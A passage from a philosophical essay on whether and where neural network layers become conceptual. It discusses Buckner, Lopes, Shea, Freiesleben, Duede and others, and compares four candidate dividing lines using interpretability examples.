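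Networks use more than one kind of operation, but the kinds alternate through most of the network, so the difference between them doesn't separate early layers from late ones. In convolutional networks, Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) distinguishes filters, which detect a pattern at a particular place, from pooling units, which combine the outputs of neighbouring filters. Transformers likewise have attention blocks and MLP blocks. Even looking up a token's embedding is a weighted sum, in which one row of the table has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.

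The move from the same operation to the same kind of feature is much weaker. Take a unit that computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

If the inputs are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1, the unit is active when the pair is fairly bright. If they are features for "man" and "unmarried", each either 0 or 1, it is active only for bachelors. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the unit's role depends on what its inputs stand for and what later layers do with its output. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) makes the related point that all layers share weighted sums at the level of single units, just as they share the physics of computer chips at a still lower level. The continuity argument's reasoning would imply that a chess program and a spreadsheet are the same kind of program because they run on the same chips.

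Repeating one operation can also turn a gradual difference into something close to a choice. Suppose every layer of a made-up network applies the function $s(x)=3x^2-2x^3$ to a single number:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Starting at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

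The inputs differ only moderately, but by the sixth layer they are at opposite ends of the scale. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar change when they mixed the embeddings of two countries, from graded responses in early layers to nearly all-or-nothing responses in later ones.

No single layer in the table marks the change from unstructured input to concepts. This is a good reason to doubt that there is a sharp line at a particular depth, but it doesn't show that the first and last layers are alike in kind. Defenders of continuity are right, though, that the first layer's simple arithmetic doesn't make it a mere receiver, since the last layer's arithmetic is just as simple.

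### From particular triangles to triangles in general

Buckner makes a more detailed case for gradual change. He starts from a puzzle in John Locke, who thought that general ideas come from experience. People see only particular triangles, but the general idea of a triangle has to cover all of them. Locke wrote that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, since nobody can picture a triangle that both has and lacks equal sides.

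Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how such an idea is possible. We can treat every picture as a point in a space where similar-looking pictures are close together. At first, triangles are mixed with squares, because a small triangle in one corner shares more pixels with a small square in that corner than with a large triangle in the middle. Filtering and pooling rearrange the points so that size, position and angle matter less. For example, if an edge filter gives 0, 8, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions, max-pooling passes on the largest number, 8. If the edge moves and the filter gives 0, 0, 8 and 0, max-pooling still passes on 8.

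After enough stages, the triangles occupy a region that a simple boundary can separate from the squares. Buckner suggests that the general idea of a triangle is something like that region. This region can include triangles with incompatible properties because it isn't a picture of any one triangle.

On Cameron Buckner's account of transformational abstraction, one format for representing things is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. This makes abstraction a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a representation becomes general. Abstraction also depends on the purpose. For example, a system has to overcome differences in an object's position to name the object, but it needs to know the position to pick the object up.

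The account allows later layers to keep detail as they form concepts. Buckner cites a 2016 study in which the deepest layers contained the most accessible information about properties such as position. He suggests that an object's properties are easier to represent once the object has been identified. A network can therefore use its late layers to recognise a chair from any angle and still have information about the angle.

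Buckner doesn't claim that this process produces concepts in the demanding sense, with standards of correctness that different people share. He also considers it an open question whether filtering and pooling alone could detect something as abstract as logical validity. His account is a good argument against a sharp line based on invariance, but it barely addresses whether recombination or inference starts at a definite point.

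### Lopes's regress

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts much of Buckner's description of convolutional networks but concludes that these networks never reach concepts at all. He adapts an argument that the philosopher Edmund Husserl made against theories like Locke's:

1. A concept has exactly the same content each time it occurs.
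2. Convolutional networks build the contents of their representations from similarities between examples.
3. Similarity presupposes identity, because two things can be similar only in some respect, and that respect must be the same for both.
4. So an explanation of concepts in terms of similarity is circular.

The first premise reflects what reasoning requires. We can infer "Abe flies" from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" only if "sparrow" has the same content in both sentences, not just roughly similar content.

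Lopes also presents the problem as a regress. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. What determines these two respects? If the answer is that the network has met similar similarities before, we can ask the same question about those, and so on without end.

His remedy is a second system, a language of thought with symbols for kinds and for logical notions such as "all" and "is identical to". When the network's state comes close enough to a stable pattern for triangles, it triggers the symbol TRIANGLE. This would put a sharp line between the two systems rather than between early and late layers, so the whole network, including its last layer, would be nonconceptual.

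The regress seems to stop earlier than Lopes thinks. The edge filter with weights −1 and +1 gives 10 for both the pixels (0, 10) and the pixels (20, 30). Its weights make the output depend only on the difference between the two pixels, so it treats these patches alike without comparing either with earlier ones. Past examples did influence the weights during training, but there were finitely many of them. Max-pooling doesn't compute similarity either, since it only picks the largest of several numbers.

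Lopes also points out that AlexNet's developers called two pictures similar for the network if their vectors in the last hidden layer were close together. The developers used this distance to examine the network, but AlexNet doesn't have to measure it to classify a picture.

Lopes could reply that the weights explain how a network sorts things, but not why a state means "triangle" rather than "triangle-like". This is a fair question, but it also arises for the symbols in his second system. He follows Fodor in holding that experience of near-triangles causes the mind to "lock" onto the property of being a triangle. If a causal connection can give a symbol its content, he needs to explain why it couldn't do the same for a direction in a network.

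The remaining requirement is that units keep the same content and enter into logical relations. We have no evidence that an ordinary image classifier meets it, but that could be due to the limits of what such classifiers do rather than to learning from similar examples.

### Steps that depend on content

Shea's distinction concerns the steps a system takes from one representation to another. A step is content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of the particular contents it connects. Moving directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is an example, since this step works for dogs and barking but doesn't help with parrots and flying. The inference about Abe is non-content-specific, because the same pattern works for sparrows, robins or anything else.

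An argument for a line could then run as follows:

1. Content-specific and non-content-specific steps differ in kind.
2. Concepts can take part in both.
3. So a representation that takes part only in content-specific steps isn't a concept.

Shea treats it as an empirical question which steps in a network belong to which kind. He finds it likely that steps between layers in image classifiers are often content-specific. Different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes, and knowing which pictures should lead to "train" doesn't help determine which should lead to "cherry". Convolution doesn't change this, because it can treat different patterns quite differently even though it treats each pattern the same way wherever it occurs.

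If this holds throughout a classifier, its last layers are on the same side of the line as its first. Shea mentions evidence that some transformer components perform relatively non-content-specific operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence. Such operations may occur almost at the start of a network, alongside content-specific ones. When Llama-2-7B assembles a word from fragments in its second block, the attention step appears to be much the same whatever the fragments are, while the MLP step depends on which fragments they are. But applying a general-purpose operation to word fragments doesn't turn them into concepts.

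The distinction is more useful for testing individual representations than for dividing up layers. The step from "spider" to "eight legs" is content-specific, like a direct step from "whale" to "mammal", which Shea counts as part of conceptual thought. To test for a step that isn't content-specific, one could tell a model that all spiders in a certain story can sing, then ask whether the animal that spins webs can sing. If replacing the "spider" representation with "ant" removed the conclusion, and the same happened with other animals and invented abilities, the model would be applying a new rule to the representation, since familiar associations between spiders and singing could hardly explain the result.

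Shea's 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface* gives an account of human thinking in which concepts bring together information from many special-purpose systems, such as those for the senses and navigation. The commentator Sarah Fisher noted that language models lack several of these systems. Replying to her in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A narrow definition might require only the general-purpose combination of representations, while a wide one might also require working memory, control of attention and the use of special-purpose systems.

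Shea leaves open whether there is a sharp natural kind here (a grouping that exists independently of how we classify things) or a set of attributes that systems have to different degrees. His distinction between kinds of computation looks like the best candidate for a difference in kind, but he doesn't use it to draw a sharp line around concepts.

### Doubts about "edges, then wheels"

All these arguments depend on the premise that late features are at least candidates for concepts. Freiesleben (2023) questions this premise in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He defines part of a network as representing a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

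He finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. Layers trained for one task often work well for another, so they can't have learned only patterns peculiar to one set of pictures. But noise that people can't see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which suggests it relies on patterns people don't use.

He is more sceptical that single units represent human concepts. His main target is a 2017 method called network dissection, which compares the region where a unit is most active with the region that people have marked as showing, say, an animal's head. The score is

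$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area covered by either region}}$$

The method counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04. If each region covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 ≈ 0.042. The best examples shown reached only about 0.3, which would take an overlap of about 46 pixels. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study found that removing units lowered accuracy for particular classes by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

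Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, make a similar charge against the textbook story of edges first and wheels later. They give three reasons:

- Common training methods discourage a network from relying on single units. One of them, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units during training.
- Units that respond to a concept often don't have its causal role. Removing a "wing" unit from a bird classifier may hardly affect how it classifies birds with different wings.
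- People share concepts partly because they need to communicate and because they face many different tasks. A classifier has no need to communicate and can often solve its one task by a shortcut.

The first two reasons count against single units more than against directions. Freiesleben's definition allows a part of a network to be a combination of units, so a direction could qualify. Small effects from removing units are also hard to interpret. If 37 units contributed equally to the score for "airplane", removing one would lower it by less than 3 per cent, but removing all of them would remove their whole contribution. Freiesleben thinks removing all 37 would probably do little, but this doesn't follow from the effects of removing fewer.

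Later interventions on language models partly meet his challenge. The "spider" representation seems to meet both of his conditions, but it comes from the middle layers and doesn't support the textbook account of image networks. The third reason is also weaker for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote to communicate.

Interventions can't show that a network's category matches ours in untested cases. Intervening on a "wing" feature could have the expected effect for every bird in an experiment, even if the feature responds to a texture that most wings happen to have. Changing the texture and the shape separately would help determine which one the feature responds to. But a mismatch with human categories wouldn't by itself make the feature nonconceptual, since a network could in principle recombine and reason with categories that people don't have.

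These doubts affect the early layers least. Freiesleben accepts that some early features closely resemble edge detectors designed by engineers. He mainly disputes that the later layers are conceptual. If he is right, there may be no conceptual layers to contrast with the early ones.

### Representation only for the engineer

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, go further and reject the idea that networks encode representations of things outside them. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how the world appears in experience. On their reading, training resembles the way past experience forms habits, and a concept is a process one carries out rather than a symbol one stores and looks up. When we imagine something red, we reuse part of the process of seeing red things, so we "imagine redly".

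Some layers are sensitive to edges, but the resulting patterns may represent edges only to the engineer who interprets them. If so, it would be a mistake to ask whether an edge feature is raw or conceptual, because the feature wouldn't represent anything to the network.

They also argue that the activation vectors engineers take from one network and use for other tasks don't represent general properties, because each vector belongs to one particular input and one can't perfectly recover that input from it. Neither reason seems decisive. Even if each whole vector belongs to one photograph, the vectors of many photographs can share a direction. And we shouldn't expect to recover a photograph from a representation of a general property, just as we can't tell from the word "dog" which dog someone saw.

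They mainly criticize the idea of symbols like those in a computer program, which stand one-to-one for things in the world, rather than representation in general. Peacocke's account of visual experience doesn't require symbols of this kind, so an early layer could have nonconceptual content even if the network has no such symbols.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation" that can be confused in this dispute. An internal state is a representation in the functional sense if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. To be one in the relational sense, it must stand for something. A network's inputs and outputs stand for things because people have assigned them meanings, such as a height in centimetres or the label "dog". Duede argues that we have no general reason to believe that the units in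 between stand for anything.

He compares deep networks with highly simplified scientific models. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with points that move on a grid. The model as a whole represents the flow, but not every detail of the grid represents a detail of the liquid. Likewise, a network could represent dogs and cats through its outputs without each hidden unit standing for part of an animal.

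This is a good reason not to assume that every unit has a meaning, but there can still be evidence that a particular feature has one. Interventions directly show that a feature is a representation in the functional sense. They support the claim that it is one in the relational sense when we can explain a whole pattern of effects only by saying what the feature stands for. Replacing "France" with "China" in Claude produced such a pattern, which doesn't depend on whether an engineer has labelled the representation. Such a pattern is harder to find for an edge filter, because its effects on the output pass through many further features.

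Beckmann and colleagues allow that an engineer might use either their own account or a representational one, depending on the process. So their reading leaves room to ask where concepts begin, but it gives a reason not to assume that every labelled feature already has content.

### Four places to draw the line

A useful line has to be based on something a network does, and there are four proposals for where to draw it. The learned-weight line is where the network first applies a weight set by training. The context line is where a representation first depends on more than one input element. The invariance line is where a feature starts to respond the same way despite differences in appearance. The recombination line is where the network can combine what it represents in new ways or output it in answer to a question.

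Five cases fall on different sides of these lines. The language-neutral feature is like those in Claude's middle layers that are active for both a text and its translation.

| | Learned weight | Context | Invariance | Recombination or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Before | Before | None | With positions only |
| Edge filter | After | After | To overall brightness | With positions only |
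| Word embedding | After | Before | To capitals and some endings | As a word; not shown for its meaning |
| Animal-head detector | After | After | Probably to some differences between animals | With positions only |
| Language-neutral feature | After | After | To the language of the text | In some tests |

The learned-weight line sharply separates what the network receives from what its own training contributes. It is therefore the right one for the claim that an input is given in the causal sense, but it is a poor guide to which features are conceptual. The hand-built curve detectors have no learned weights, yet they respond to curves in nearly the same way as the trained ones, so it would be strange to call the hand-built detectors raw material and the trained ones conceptual.

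The context line is also sharp once we choose what counts as an input element. If the elements are tokens, a language model crosses it in the first attention block. If they are letters, the tokenizer has already combined several of them before the model computes anything. A vision transformer also combines the pixels within each patch before it combines information across patches. Even a network with random weights combines input elements, so crossing this line doesn't require learning or concepts.

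Invariance doesn't give a sharp line. An edge filter is unaffected by a uniform change in brightness, some features in the next layer are also unaffected by which side is dark, and features much deeper in a language model are unaffected by a change of language. A researcher could set a threshold, such as requiring a text and its translation to share half their active features. That would be useful for comparing layers, but a different threshold would move the line. There is also no single scale for comparing an edge filter's invariance to brightness with an embedding's invariance to capitalization.

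The recombination line is the most relevant to concepts, but researchers can't yet locate it exactly. Free combination alone is too weak a test, since any brightness can occur at any position in a pixel array. Requiring the network to report a content is a stricter test, but the result depends on what the network can output. An ordinary classifier can't answer a question about an edge or a head, however well it represents them. Even in Claude, whether a content is available can depend on the task. In one case, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author it named but not the language it wrote in.

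The change Gurnee and colleagues found around layer 38 is the closest thing to a natural boundary. The country mixtures and the Jacobian lens both show a change at roughly this depth, which suggests that something about the processing really changes there. But not every representation after that depth is necessarily available for reasoning, and some earlier ones may be.

The pixel falls on the unstructured side of all four lines and the language-neutral feature on the conceptual side, but the cases in between are mixed. The edge filter is past the context line and the word embedding isn't, although the embedding groups "follow" with "followed" and is closer to being something the model can report. The head detector gets no further than the edge filter on recombination. Calling all three "early features" therefore hides these differences, which matter more than distance from the input in deciding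 whether a feature is conceptual.
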